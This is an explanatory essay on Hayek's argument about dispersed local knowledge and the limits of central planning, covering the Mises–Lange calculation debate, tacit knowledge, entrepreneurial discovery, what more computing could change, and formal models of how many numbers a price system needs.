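# Hayek's argument about local knowledge and the limits of central direction

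## What did Hayek argue against central planning?

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist who spent much of the 1930s and 1940s arguing that no single office could run a modern economy well. His best-known statement of this case is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a twelve-page essay in the *American Economic Review*. He argued that good economic decisions depend on facts scattered among millions of people, such as details about a particular machine or customer, and that nobody can gather them all in one place in time to use them. The essay matters again because AI systems can read far more than any planning board could, and one person can now set goals for many of them at once.

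### The dispute before 1945

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had started the debate twenty-five years earlier. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asked how a state that owned every factory, mine and railway would know whether it was using them well. He granted that its citizens could still swap cigars for cigarettes, that money could circulate, and that the authorities might know exactly which goods people wanted most. But because the state would own all the production goods, meaning the machines, ore, coal and half-finished parts used to make other goods, nobody would buy or sell them. They would therefore have no prices, and without prices the authorities could not calculate what anything cost.

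Mises gave the example of a new railway line, which would make freight cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery to build. If everything is priced in money, ordinary accounting can show whether the saving is bigger than the outlay. This can't be worked out in hours and tonnes, because nothing fixes how many hours a tonne is worth. The state could still decide whether to build the line, but it would be guessing, or "groping in the dark" as Mises called it, and could not find out afterwards whether it had guessed right.

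One possible reply was that economists could already describe a market economy as a large set of equations with the prices as unknowns, so perhaps a ministry could solve the equations and do without the market. Hayek's 1940 article *Socialist Calculation* quotes the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who counted 70,699 equations for an economy of 100 people and 700 goods and called the number for a nation of forty million "fabulous". Computers now routinely solve systems of 70,000 equations, but Pareto's other objection has held up better. He called it absurd to suppose that anyone could collect the figures to put into the equations.

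Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, entered the debate in 1936 and 1937 with a proposal that Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* calls "market socialism". Under his scheme, planners would not need to solve the equations. Consumer goods and labour would still be traded in markets, but a Central Planning Board would set all other prices, and managers of state enterprises would have to treat them as fixed. Each manager would choose the cheapest method at those prices and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. If steel ran short, the board would raise its price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. The initial prices could be arbitrary, since any mistake would show up as a shortage or a surplus.

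The American economist Fred Taylor had proposed trial and error of this kind in 1928, and the idea also became associated with Abba Lerner. Mises Daily, which opposes the scheme, calls it the "Lange-Lerner solution" but concedes that virtually all economists acclaimed it. Lange suggested putting up a statue of Mises in the planning board's great hall to thank him for making socialists face the problem. Andy Denis, an economist at City University London, cites a 1948 survey in *Economic calculation* (2014). Its author, Abram Bergson, reported general agreement that Mises's argument, on at least one reading, was "without much force".

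So Hayek was writing in 1945 for a profession that mostly thought his side had lost.

### What a planner would have to know

Hayek first conceded that if one mind knew every resource, every method of production and every preference, it could work out the best use of resources by logic alone. Economists had already shown that, for resources to be used in the best way, the rate at which one can substitute for another must be the same in all their uses.

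For example, one factory might need ten extra hours of labour to maintain its output after giving up a tonne of steel, while another could maintain its output with twenty fewer hours if it received that tonne. Moving the steel from the first to the second would leave total output unchanged and free ten hours of labour. Steel should keep moving until an extra tonne would replace the same amount of labour in both factories, because further transfers would then bring no gain.

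The calculation is trivial for anyone who has both figures, ten and twenty. Economists call such figures data, Latin for "things given", and Hayek asked to whom they are given. The economist who makes up the example has both, but in a real economy somebody at the first factory knows one, somebody at the second knows the other, and either person may be partly wrong. The knowledge a planner would need exists only as scattered pieces, incomplete and often contradictory. Showing that these pieces would determine an answer if one person had them all does not show how to find the answer when nobody does. Hayek accused Joseph Schumpeter, a leading economist of the day, of confusing the two.

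Hayek also defined "planning" carefully. Anybody who decides in advance how to use resources is planning, whether in a ministry or in a shop ordering stock. Central planning, in his definition, is the direction of the whole economic system by one authority according to one unified plan. Competition is also planning, done by many separate people. The dispute is therefore about who should plan. Hayek thought the answer depended on whether it is easier to give a central authority all the relevant knowledge or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans to everyone else's.

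Hayek admitted that a panel of experts could hold the best available scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. He was interested in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", or local knowledge, which consists of facts about one machine, one customer or one moment rather than general rules. One person knows that a machine stands idle for part of the day, and another knows of a surplus stock that could be used when supply is interrupted. Some people make their living from such facts. A shipper fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, which are cargo ships without a fixed route, and an estate agent deals almost entirely in temporary openings. Hayek noticed that people tended to look down on these trades, as though profiting from knowing a fact at the right time were slightly dishonest, while they admired the engineer who designed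 a better ship. He thought using such opportunities was as useful to society as using the invention.

Hayek argued that local knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decisions that depend on it, or if others make them with that person's "active coöperation". The second condition leaves room for a central authority that consults people closely and then decides for itself, and Hayek never quite explains in the essay why that would fail.

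### Change, and what totals hide

Part of Hayek's case against central planning was that economic problems arise only from change. If a detailed plan could stand for years, it would be much easier to draw up. Mises had already conceded that an unchanging economy could do without cost calculation, and Hayek had conceded in 1940 that trial and error under Lange's scheme would eventually succeed if conditions stayed constant. The force of the objection therefore depends on how often circumstances change compared with how quickly central planners can respond.

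Hayek didn't measure how often firms must adjust to changing conditions, though this could be measured. He appealed to what every businessman knows, that two managers with the same equipment can end up with very different costs and that keeping costs from rising takes constant effort. He also pointed out that even a highly mechanised plant depends on getting roof tiles and stationery at short notice from other firms. These points are plausible, but they are thin support for a claim about frequency.

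Hayek thought economists overlooked daily changes because they worked with totals, which look stable. National output holds steady because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, but economists who look only at the totals miss these adjustments. Aggregation, or adding unlike things into one figure, also loses the differences that matter for a particular decision. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a commentary on Hayek's essay, the economist Eli Dourado supposes that he wants more eggs this week and his neighbour wants fewer by the same number. The neighbourhood's total demand for eggs is unchanged, but the right distribution of eggs is different.

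Hayek had made the same point more forcefully ten years earlier, in the closing essay of *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a volume of papers by Pierson, Mises and others that he edited. A planner who wanted to use resources as economically as competing firms do would have to list each lathe separately, with its own wear and location, rather than enter "lathes, 400" in a table. Two crates of the same product in different towns, or of different ages, would count as different goods, so the plan would have nearly as many "goods" as there were objects in the country.

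Hayek's 1945 argument is narrower than readers often remember. He wrote that local knowledge cannot reach a central authority "in statistical form", which does not rule out some richer kind of report, a possibility he did not discuss. He also said little there about what Michael Polanyi named tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot put into words, and which no report could convey in full.

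### What the "man on the spot" still lacks

Hayek therefore concluded that the final decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", who sees changes directly and knows what resources are available to meet them. But he added that the man on the spot knows little beyond his own surroundings, a difficulty that supporters of decentralisation sometimes overlook. Almost any event anywhere might affect what this man should do, and he cannot follow them all.

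Hayek argued that a person deciding how to use resources does not need to know why one of them has become scarce. If one size of screw has become hard to get, he only needs to know how much harder it is to get than the things he might use instead, and he can learn that from prices. A price signal is a price used in this way, to convey how scarce something is without the reasons why. Hayek added that even a single all-knowing planner would want numbers of this sort. Faced with a small change, the planner would give each resource an index of importance and adjust by it, rather than rethink every link between ends and means in the economy.

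Hayek's best-known example is tin. A new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears. A few people learn of it directly and start bidding for tin or moving it to the new use. Others notice the gaps this leaves elsewhere and fill them from other sources. The price rises, so users who know nothing about the cause use less tin and turn to substitutes. Demand rises for the substitutes, and then for whatever can replace them.

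Most of the tin users never learn whether demand rose or supply fell, and Hayek thought it significant that this does not matter. They also don't need to know where the more urgent need arose or who benefits when they economise. A central board allocating tin by order would need much of that information, and would also have to know how easily each user could make do with less. Hayek claimed only that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that the market's answer is perfect. He also said that the price system works less well as prices grow more rigid.

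Lange's board would also supply prices, but Hayek had argued in 1940 that they would come late, because the board could act only after enterprises had reported, officials had checked the reports and resolved contradictions, and everyone had been notified of the new price. The board could also set prices only for broad classes of goods. If a part ran short in one town, its official price would stay the same until the board acted, and meanwhile no manager could justify paying extra to fix the shortage quickly. Ships, buildings and much heavy machinery are made to order and rarely repeated, so the board would have to examine every bidder's estimate or approve them unexamined.

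The objection is strong against the scheme as Lange and his fellow advocate H. D. Dickinson left it, partly because neither said how long a price would stay in force. Lange wrote in one place as if errors would show at the end of an accounting period and in another as if the board would adjust prices constantly. But Hayek again only asserted the size of the disadvantage. He called it "a matter of practical judgment" and found it hard to believe that anybody would judge otherwise.

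### A comparison, not a proof of impossibility

Hayek accepted more than once that central planning could exist, though readers often credit him with proving it impossible. In the 1935 essay he wrote that nobody was questioning the possibility of planning, only the possibility of successful planning. He expected a planned economy to keep its factories running, and he saw no reason why its output should stay below the pre-planning level. But he predicted lower output than under a working price system in otherwise similar circumstances, because some industries would grow too large and some methods would not suit their surroundings. In 1940 he found "no logical impossibility" in a board that knew everything and could change any price at once. In the tin passage of 1945, he allowed that a single mind with all the information might, just conceivably, reach the market's solution.

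Hayek argued that in a large, constantly changing economy, people's knowledge is used more fully when those who have it make the decisions themselves, guided by a summary of what others know, than when they send it to a central planner and wait for instructions.

On one reading, Mises made a different kind of argument. In *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, a postscript to Mises's 1920 essay, the economist Joseph Salerno holds that Mises meant "impossible" literally, and that his point was separate from any complaint about planners lacking decentralised knowledge. Denis thinks it more sensible to read Mises's argument as one of degree, like Hayek's. There is little doubt that Hayek's argument is one of degree, so the Soviet economy's decades of production do not refute it. Waste in a planned economy is not enough to confirm it either, since badly motivated managers could waste just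 as much with perfect information.

### Two arguments that can come apart

Hayek's 1945 essay mixes an argument for local decisions with an argument for prices. The first is that the relevant facts are known locally and get lost or arrive too late when sent to a central authority, so the authority should leave each decision to whoever has the local knowledge it depends on. The second is that people who decide locally also need information about the wider economy, and that market prices provide it in the most concise form.

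Someone can accept the case for local decisions but reject the case for prices. Hayek's own favourite comparison separates the two, though he did not remark on it. In 1940 he likened Lange's economy to an attacking army in which every man moves only by special command and by the exact distance headquarters orders, and the market to an army whose men may seize any opening they find. The second army is better because it delegates decisions, but it has no prices, so its units must coordinate in some other way, such as through a shared objective or messages between them.

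Lange accepted much of both cases. In his scheme, managers chose their own methods and used prices to guide their decisions. He disagreed with Hayek about where the prices should come from. Denis argues that economic calculation needs many independently controlled units but not private owners. Mises had denied this, writing that if a state coal trust supplies a state iron trust, no genuine price can form between them unless each owns what it works with.

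Prices can also leave out local knowledge. Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The villagers know what they would lose, but the money calculation includes the beauty of the place only through any loss of tourist traffic. That beauty might still be a good reason not to build.

The two cases therefore need different evidence. The case for prices needs evidence that a price gives people enough to act on without the reasons behind it, and that it changes quickly enough. The case for local decisions needs evidence that a foreman's knowledge gets lost or becomes outdated when he reports it upward. In 1945 Hayek argued that this could happen because reports take time and statistical tables leave out detail, but a better reporting system might reduce both problems.

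## Why can some knowledge not be passed to a centre?

Besides slow reports and coarse tables, there are at least five reasons why a foreman's knowledge can fail to reach a centre (whoever directs the work from a distance). The centre may receive more reports than it can read. The foreman may be unable to put what he knows into words, may not realise that it matters, or may have a reason to lie about it. And some of what the centre needs may be unknown to everybody, because nobody has yet tried what would reveal it. People often treat all of these as one problem, "the knowledge problem", which is the name that Lavoie (1985), in *National Economic Planning*, gave to the argument of Mises and Hayek. But Hayek deserves the credit for only some of them, and they have different remedies.

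### Volume and delay

The simplest obstacle is volume. Any centre has a limited processing capacity, which is the amount of reported information it can take in and use before it must decide. Suppose a ministry employs 500 clerks who can each read and act on 80 returns a day, and 100,000 workshops each send in one. The clerks get through 40,000, and the other 60,000 go unused, however accurate and punctual they are. Hayek only implied this difficulty in his 1945 essay. He doubted that a board could integrate everyone's knowledge and then issue orders, but he did not discuss how much a board could read. He came closer to discussing it in 1935, when he described a plan that needed a separate entry for every lathe.

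Even a centre with plenty of clerks can receive information too late to use it. Suppose a tramp steamer lies half empty in port and sails at six on Tuesday evening. The agent on the quay reports the space at noon, but the shipping office takes until Wednesday to check the report, find a cargo and send its order. The report was accurate, but the ship has already left. Delay is central to the 1945 essay, in which Hayek called the economic problem "mainly one of rapid adaptation". A centre can use local knowledge only if the report and its answer take less time than the opportunity lasts. The steamer's agent had six hours, so a telephone might have saved the cargo, but a driver who has to brake has no time to consult anyone.

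### A thousand tyres and a thousand trucks

Hayek's other explicit reason in 1945 was aggregation. A small example shows how much damage it can do without anybody making a mistake.

A transport ministry has 1,000 trucks off the road, each waiting for one tyre, and 1,000 tyres in store. The planner sees that the totals match and reports no shortage, but the tyres come in two sizes, so there may be too few of one size.

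| | Size A | Size B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres in stock | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Trucks waiting | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Trucks that can run | 400 | 300 | 700 |

So 300 trucks stand idle for want of a size B tyre, while 300 size A tyres lie unused. To get the right answer, the planner has to take the smaller of stock and need for each size and then add: min(700, 400) + min(300, 600) = 700. He added first and compared afterwards, which gives min(1,000, 1,000) = 1,000. Adding first never understates how many trucks can run, and it overstates the number whenever one size is in surplus and another is short, because the surplus cancels the shortage in the totals. The error can be as large as the whole fleet. If every tyre were size A and every truck took size B, the totals would still match, but no truck could run.

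Reporting the sizes separately, with four numbers instead of two, reveals the shortage but not where the tyres are. Suppose 200 of the size B tyres are at a northern depot where 150 trucks need them, and the other 100 are in the south, where 450 trucks need them. Only 250 of these 600 trucks can run until somebody moves the 50 spare tyres south. More detailed reports avoid the problems of aggregation but increase the volume of data. With two sizes, 50 depots and three grades of wear, this one product takes up 300 lines in the table.

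Nobody can say in general which distinctions a report to the centre should keep, because that depends on the decision it will be used for. An official ordering next year's rubber can ignore tyre sizes, but a mechanic has to fit the right one. Whoever designs the reporting form therefore has to guess what decisions people will want to make with it. The mechanic doesn't need the form, because he finds out that a tyre is the wrong size when he tries to fit it.

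### Knowing more than one can tell

The tyre sizes could be written on a form, but people also have knowledge that they cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, called this knowledge tacit. He summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi used the human face as an example. People can pick out a friend in a crowd without being able to say which features they went by. He argued that they attend from the features to the face. They are aware of the nose and brow only as clues, and lose sight of the whole if they focus on each clue in turn. He thought skills worked the same way, so a pianist who starts watching her fingers will stumble. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. To correct a given lean, a rider steers into a curve whose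 sharpness varies inversely with the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to balance.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay in defence of markets, describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when she meets a local business owner who wants longer to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since they last met, but she couldn't list these signs for head office. Howes (2020), in *F.A. Hayek on the Discovery Use and Transmission of Knowledge*, finds this common inside firms, where staff pass on some of what they know about their craft, colleagues and customers, but much of the rest stays tacit, sometimes indefinitely.

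The bank manager can still tell head office not to extend the loan, even though she can't convey her reasons. Head office may trust her, which in effect delegates the decision, or overrule her without knowing those reasons. It will struggle to weigh her unease against that of forty other managers, though it could partly remedy this by asking every manager for a score out of ten and checking the scores against later defaults. Tacit knowledge is therefore less of a barrier to central direction than it first appears, at least where the same kind of judgment comes up often and somebody records how it turned out.

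The sociologist Harry Collins has done the most to clarify how far tacit knowledge can be passed on. In the early 1970s he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found none that had succeeded using the published papers alone. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he classified tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit.

Some knowledge goes unspoken because people keep secrets, assume that everybody knows, or can't tell what the listener is missing. Any particular piece of this knowledge could go into a report if somebody took the trouble. Other knowledge is bodily, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins argued that people can't balance by following written instructions because they react too slowly. On his account, a rider could follow them if gravity were so weak that a bicycle took minutes to topple, and a fast enough machine can follow them on Earth.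 Communities also hold some knowledge in common. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires a sense of when to catch a driver's eye and how much room to expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. People pick it up by living among others who have it.

Collins argues that only the knowledge held by a community is impossible in principle to make explicit. Some planners have it too, because they grew up in the same city, but they can't get it from a report and will lose touch with it if they never leave the office. Whether machines can learn it from records of what people say and do is a separate dispute.

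### Did Hayek mean tacit knowledge?

Lavoie treated Hayek and Polanyi as making the same objection to planning. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), he blamed the failure of virtually all planning proposals on a mistaken idea of knowledge, which Polanyi called "objectivist" and Hayek "rationalistic". In another, reprinted in AdamSmithWorks' *Extras* (2023), he granted that a planning agency could collect "mountains of data" but argued that, in the relevant sense, "the data do not exist". He meant that the knowledge behind economic decisions does not exist as a set of explicit statements that an agency could collect. Lavoie insisted that the argument belonged to Mises, Hayek and Israel Kirzner and that he had only renamed it, though he acknowledged how much Polanyi had shaped his ideas.

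The 1945 essay gives only a little support to the reading that some knowledge can't be put into words. Anyone could describe Hayek's examples of an idle machine, surplus stock or a ship's empty hold in a few words. He did remark on how much people have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training, and he was probably thinking partly of skill, but he never wrote that they couldn't describe what they had learned. His reasons were that passing the knowledge to a centre takes too long and that it can't be put into statistical form.

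By 1968 Hayek had changed his argument. In a lecture at Kiel, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he said that most of a person's useful skills are not ones he could "recite in detail or report to a government agency". He thought much of this knowledge is an ability to detect certain conditions, which people can use well only when they learn from the market what others want and how urgently.

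Oğuz (2010), in *Hayek on tacit knowledge*, traces Hayek's shift from writing about "techniques of thought" in the 1930s to "tacit knowledge" in the 1960s. He concludes that Hayek often used Polanyi's concept but did not go as far as approving its implications. Hayek also knew that Polanyi meant more than "knowing-how", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for being able to do something, but preferred not to stress the difference. Oğuz and Şengün (2011), in *Mystery of the unknown*, find that researchers who study organisations usually miss this difference and cite Polanyi when they mean Ryle.

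Polanyi thought that all knowledge, including science, rests partly on things the knower can't state. In his 1945 essay, Hayek had conceded that a panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, and based his case on local knowledge instead. If Polanyi was right, the distinction Hayek relied on is less clear, because nobody can fully write down the experts' knowledge either.

Some of Hayek's supporters agree that the tacit argument came later. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who writes the newsletter Knowledge Problem, distinguishes the difficulty of coordinating scattered private knowledge from the difficulty that some knowledge is inarticulate or arises only in the act of exchange. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, she writes that Hayek had not fully developed the second point in 1945. Boettke, in *Information and Knowledge*, credits the modern Austrian school with recognising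 that economic knowledge depends on its context. Hayek said fairly plainly in 1945 that a centre can't collect scattered knowledge fast enough, though the Cosmos Institute essay calls this reading of him "dangerously wrong". The tacit reading fits his 1968 lecture much better than the 1945 essay.

### Facts that nobody thinks to report, and facts that people distort

A person may be able to state a fact but never think to mention it. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, a philosophical paper about software companies, Gogoll (2026) describes a developer who knows that a cache, or temporary store, keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. She sees this as an ordinary technical trade-off. A manager would see it as a decision about privacy, but has never heard of the cache. In another of Gogoll's cases, a data engineer at an insurer adds a step that converts addresses into map locations,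 which lets the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood influence customers' risk scores. He considers the step routine data preparation.

These are illustrations rather than documented incidents, but they show the obstacle clearly. Both people would answer truthfully if asked, but nobody asks, because the people who could see why the question matters don't know enough to ask it. A checklist helps only with trouble that somebody has met before. The 1945 essay takes for granted that local people will always see which changes are relevant, since Hayek describes them as people "who know directly of the relevant changes". In 1968 he added that prices direct people's attention. A rise in the price of tin makes its users look again at tin they had been wasting. The cache has no such price, and Gogoll argues that ethically important knowledge in general has nothing like the price system to bring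 it together.

All these obstacles can arise even when people report honestly. Others arise because people gain by misleading the centre. Suppose a depot manager needs 60 tyres and knows that the ministry cuts every request by a third, so he asks for 90. A newcomer who asks for the 60 she needs gets 40, and next year she asks for 90 as well. If the ministry notices this and cuts harder, the managers will ask for still more, and soon the figures will mostly reflect their guesses about how much the ministry will cut.

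Hayek did not discuss false reports in 1945. In 1968 he warned against making too much of incentives, because he thought prices served mainly to show people what to do rather than to make them work harder. Economists built formal models of biased reporting in principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party delegates work to another who knows more and may want something different. Gogoll rightly keeps the software cases apart from this theory, because the developer may be willing to speak and the manager willing to listen, yet the fact still doesn't reach the manager. Rewarding honesty would not help the developer see that the cache matters, while a longer form would only give the depot manager more room to exaggerate.

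### Alertness

Kirzner, a student of Mises, gave the most influential account of how people come to notice what they have overlooked. The Cosmos Institute essay retells his story of a mother who cannot soothe her teething child until a travelling salesman offers her a colourful toy for five dollars. The toy works at once. Then she sees that it is just marbles in a clear plastic container, and that she could have made one from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar.

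The mother already had every fact she needed. In Kirzner's view, she lacked alertness, a readiness to notice opportunities that nobody has pointed out. Alertness differs from searching, because someone who looks up a telephone number knows what she is missing and can judge whether it is worth the effort. The mother did not know there was anything to look for. In *How Markets Work*, Kirzner puts entrepreneurs at the centre of the market process because they find and exploit profit opportunities that others have failed to seize.

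This is a real difficulty for a centre that hopes to succeed by collecting everything. It could hold a record of every marble and every teething child in the country and still miss the opportunity, as the mother did. But the story is an odd argument for the man on the spot, because the mother was on the spot and a salesman who had never seen her kitchen noticed what she had missed. Alertness is a reason to let many people look for opportunities, wherever they are. To turn it into an argument for markets, Kirzner also needed the claim that the prospect of profit makes people more alert than an official's salary does. That may well be true, but it is a claim about motives, and the story provides no evidence for it.

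### Knowledge that does not exist until someone acts

Hayek's 1968 lecture was about facts that nobody could have reported to a centre, because nobody knew them. He described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used", including which things are worth making and how scarce they are. He pointed out that it would be absurd to hold a race or an examination if everyone knew the winner in advance, and he thought the same of competition in business. He therefore found it ridiculous that textbooks defined perfect competition as a state in which everybody already knows what competing is supposed to reveal.

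Kiesling applies this to a can of sparkling water. She would not know what she would pay for one if somebody asked her out of the blue. She thinks she learns what the water is worth to her only when she has to choose. At an airport, she can pay $1.99 for a can or fill her bottle free at a fountain. After walking five miles on a hot day, she can buy one for $1.49 at a café beside a golf range. The Cosmos Institute essay makes a larger claim about the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. The company's market researchers had repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The essay argues that the preference for the Walkman came partly from the product's existence, so no survey could have found it.

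Sony may have created a new preference or uncovered one that people already had without knowing it. Either way, nobody could have told a centre about it, which is enough to defeat any plan based entirely on reports. This does not show that only competition can supply the missing knowledge, although many defenders of markets conclude that it does.

The Walkman itself is a good reason for doubt. Akio Morita, who pushed it through against the objections of the rest of the company, was Sony's co-founder, and within Sony he was the centre. The reports he received were wrong, he overruled them, and sales showed that he was right. A state-owned shop could learn about sparkling water in much the same way, by putting cans on sale at $1.99 and counting how many people bought them. Lange's scheme would have allowed this because it kept a market for consumer goods. If some knowledge comes only from acting,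 then a centre has to experiment and revise its plans, but nothing in the argument shows that it can't.

Hayek had a better argument, about who decides what to try. He said in 1968 that old habits change when a few people are free to experiment and their success forces others to copy them, and that this process breaks down if a majority can stop them. As a rough illustration, if each new product has a one in ten chance of succeeding and the attempts fail independently, five attempts give a 41 per cent chance of at least one success, and fifty give 99.5 per cent. A centre could order fifty attempts, but they would not be independent if a single committee approved them all. If the committee believed that nobody wants a tape player that can't record, it would approve only players that record.

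Separate firms avoid this when they disagree, although they also copy each other's mistakes. A centre could get some of the same benefit by giving fifty teams their own budgets and letting them ignore its opinion. That would be delegation, and it would concede much of Hayek's case for local decisions, but not his case for market prices or private ownership. Competing firms have another advantage because a firm whose product fails will eventually run out of money, whereas a centre can keep funding its failures.

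The size of these advantages is hard to judge, and Hayek thought nobody could measure it. Competition is useful only when nobody already knows the facts it is meant to discover, and an observer who doesn't know those facts can't tell how many remain undiscovered. He allowed only a broad comparison between societies that rely on competition and societies that don't. He thought the history of civilisation settled that comparison in favour of competition, but he gave no particular evidence for this sweeping verdict.

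Hayek also said that an artificial test, with the facts fixed in advance, would be "of little interest". The economist Vernon Smith had been running such tests since 1956. In his laboratory markets, each buyer had a private limit on what to pay and each seller had a private cost, so the experimenter could work out the correct price beforehand. The traders knew only their own figures, yet they usually came close to that price within a few rounds. Smith (2015), in *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’*, says Hayek's ideas about competition were an important part of the justification for such experiments. The experiments are good evidence that trading can bring scattered knowledge together, but they can't show that it creates knowledge, because the experimenter set all the figures. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, likewise treats using dispersed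 knowledge and creating new knowledge as separate benefits claimed for competition. A market might be much better at one than at the other.

### What more computing could change

In 1968, Hayek admitted that competition produces less than people could produce if all the knowledge that anyone had "or could acquire" were available at one point and somebody could enter it into a computer. He also called the cost of competition considerable. But he objected that nobody knew how to get the knowledge to that point, so he thought it fair to compare the market only with methods that people could use.

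More computing power could largely remove the obstacle of volume. It would shorten delays by speeding up sorting and calculating, though somebody must still notice the change and carry out the order. It would also make most aggregation unnecessary, because a centre that can handle 300 lines for each product, or 300 million, has little reason to add them up. But a computer can only keep distinctions that somebody has recorded. If the storeman never wrote down the tyre sizes, the planner's total will be as misleading as before.

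Faster calculation also helps with bodily skills, as Collins argued. It would not make people say what they have left unspoken, and on his account it would not give a machine the knowledge that people get from belonging to a community. A program that read both the cache settings and the privacy policy might catch the 72-hour problem that the developer missed, if both were on file. Another program might compare the depot manager's request with the number of trucks he has registered, but he would still gain by exaggerating, so he might start registering trucks that don't exist. Calculation cannot supply the result of a trial that nobody has run, although it could help people choose better trials and run them more cheaply.

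The economist Daron Acemoglu has asked whether Hayek would have accepted central planning if planners' computers had improved enormously. Kiesling replies that Acemoglu has misread Hayek, whose argument she takes to be about limits of the human mind that no computer can overcome. Her reply works for tacit knowledge and for preferences that form only when people choose. But Acemoglu's question is a fair one to ask of the 1945 essay, because the obstacles Hayek states or implies there are volume, delay and aggregation, which are the ones that more computing does most to reduce.

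## What do mathematical models show about reporting and local decision?

Economists have modelled in detail two of the seven obstacles to reporting: the volume of reports and the temptation to slant them. In the models of volume, everybody is honest, and the question is how many numbers people must send before anyone can tell what to do. In the models of slanted reports, sending a message takes no time or effort, but the sender's aims differ from the centre's.

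### How many numbers a market needs

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who had studied under Hayek in London and later assisted Lange in Chicago, set up the framework for counting messages. He treated a market and a planning board as procedures of the same general kind. In each, somebody posts a message, such as a list of prices with a proposed trade for everyone. Each person compares it with his own tastes and possessions, which nobody else can see, and accepts or rejects it. Once everybody accepts, a fixed rule turns the message into an outcome. Hurwicz then asked how many separate numbers a message must contain for the outcome always to be efficient, meaning nobody could gain unless somebody else lost.

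Suppose Ann and Ben trade bread and wine. The market's message needs only two numbers, the price of a bottle in loaves and the number of bottles Ann buys. If a bottle costs three loaves and Ann buys two, she must hand over six loaves, and Ben's trade is the reverse of hers. With n people and L goods, there are L − 1 relative prices. Each person's trade takes L − 1 quantities, because the budget fixes the last one, and one person's trade is whatever balances all the others. The total is

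(L − 1) + (n − 1)(L − 1) = n(L − 1).

For 1,000 people and 100 goods, this makes 99 prices and 98,901 quantities, or 99,000 numbers.

Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, and Hurwicz in 1977, showed that no efficient procedure of this kind needs fewer numbers. Segal (2006) explains that their results cover economies with convex preferences, in which people like a mixture of two bundles at least as well as the worse of the two, and procedures whose messages change continuously with people's circumstances. Without a condition like continuity, the count would mean little, because a procedure could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, turning 0.12 and 0.34 into 0.1324. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the minimum to economies that also produce goods, provided production is convex too, which excludes economies of scale.

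Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that only the market reaches this minimum while leaving nobody worse off than they started, if the messages meet some further technical conditions.

These theorems are the best formal support for Hayek's claim that prices are a compact message. But the saving can be small. Jordan started with an economy in which each person spends a fixed share of his wealth on each good. With 100 goods, 99 shares and the 100 amounts he owns describe him completely. A planner who collected all this from 1,000 people would need 199,000 numbers, about twice the market's 99,000. Nearly all of the market's numbers are quantities traded, which any procedure has to settle.

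Jordan compared the market with a rule that maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, again without leaving anybody worse off. That rule needs nL numbers, which is 100,000 in this example, or about one per cent more than the market. The market saves much more when tastes can vary more widely. If people's preferences can take any convex shape, no finite list of numbers can describe them in full, but the market's message still contains 99,000 numbers.

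The condition that nobody may lose also matters. Jordan gave an example in which everybody's taste for one good is counted double before the market opens. The outcome is still efficient and the messages are no longer than in an ordinary market, but different people gain, and some may end up worse off than before they traded. A centre that wants to redistribute wealth therefore doesn't always need more information than a market does.

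The count is also the same whoever announces the prices. Lange's board could post them and the managers could accept or reject them, using exactly as many numbers as a market. The theorems count only the numbers needed to check a proposal that somebody has already found. Hayek objected that Lange's board would find the right prices too late, and the count doesn't measure how long finding them takes.

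### When goods are worth more together

The proofs by Mount, Reiter and Jordan don't apply to goods that can't be divided, such as a building or a radio licence. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) covers these goods and proves a stronger result about prices. Any procedure that finds the most valuable allocation must reveal a set of prices that supports it, even if the procedure doesn't use prices. Prices support an allocation if, at those prices, each person would choose what the allocation gives him and no other allocation would bring in more money.

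An example with one painting and two collectors shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben have said enough to establish that Ann should get the painting. Ann may have said only that it is worth at least £600 to her, and Ben that it is worth at most £550 to him. At any price between £550 and £600, Ann would buy and Ben would decline. If Ann's value could still be as low as £500 and Ben's as high as £550, no price would be sure to do this, and nobody could yet say that Ann should have the painting. Nisan and Segal extended this reasoning to any number of people and items. They assumed that everybody tells the truth, so prices are needed here even when nobody lies.

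*The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) proves a similar result for a large class of collective decisions, with a set of options for each person in place of a price list. Segal describes the result as formalising Hayek's insight about prices. That is partly fair, but a ministry that collected every valuation could calculate supporting prices from them and satisfy the theorem without opening a market.

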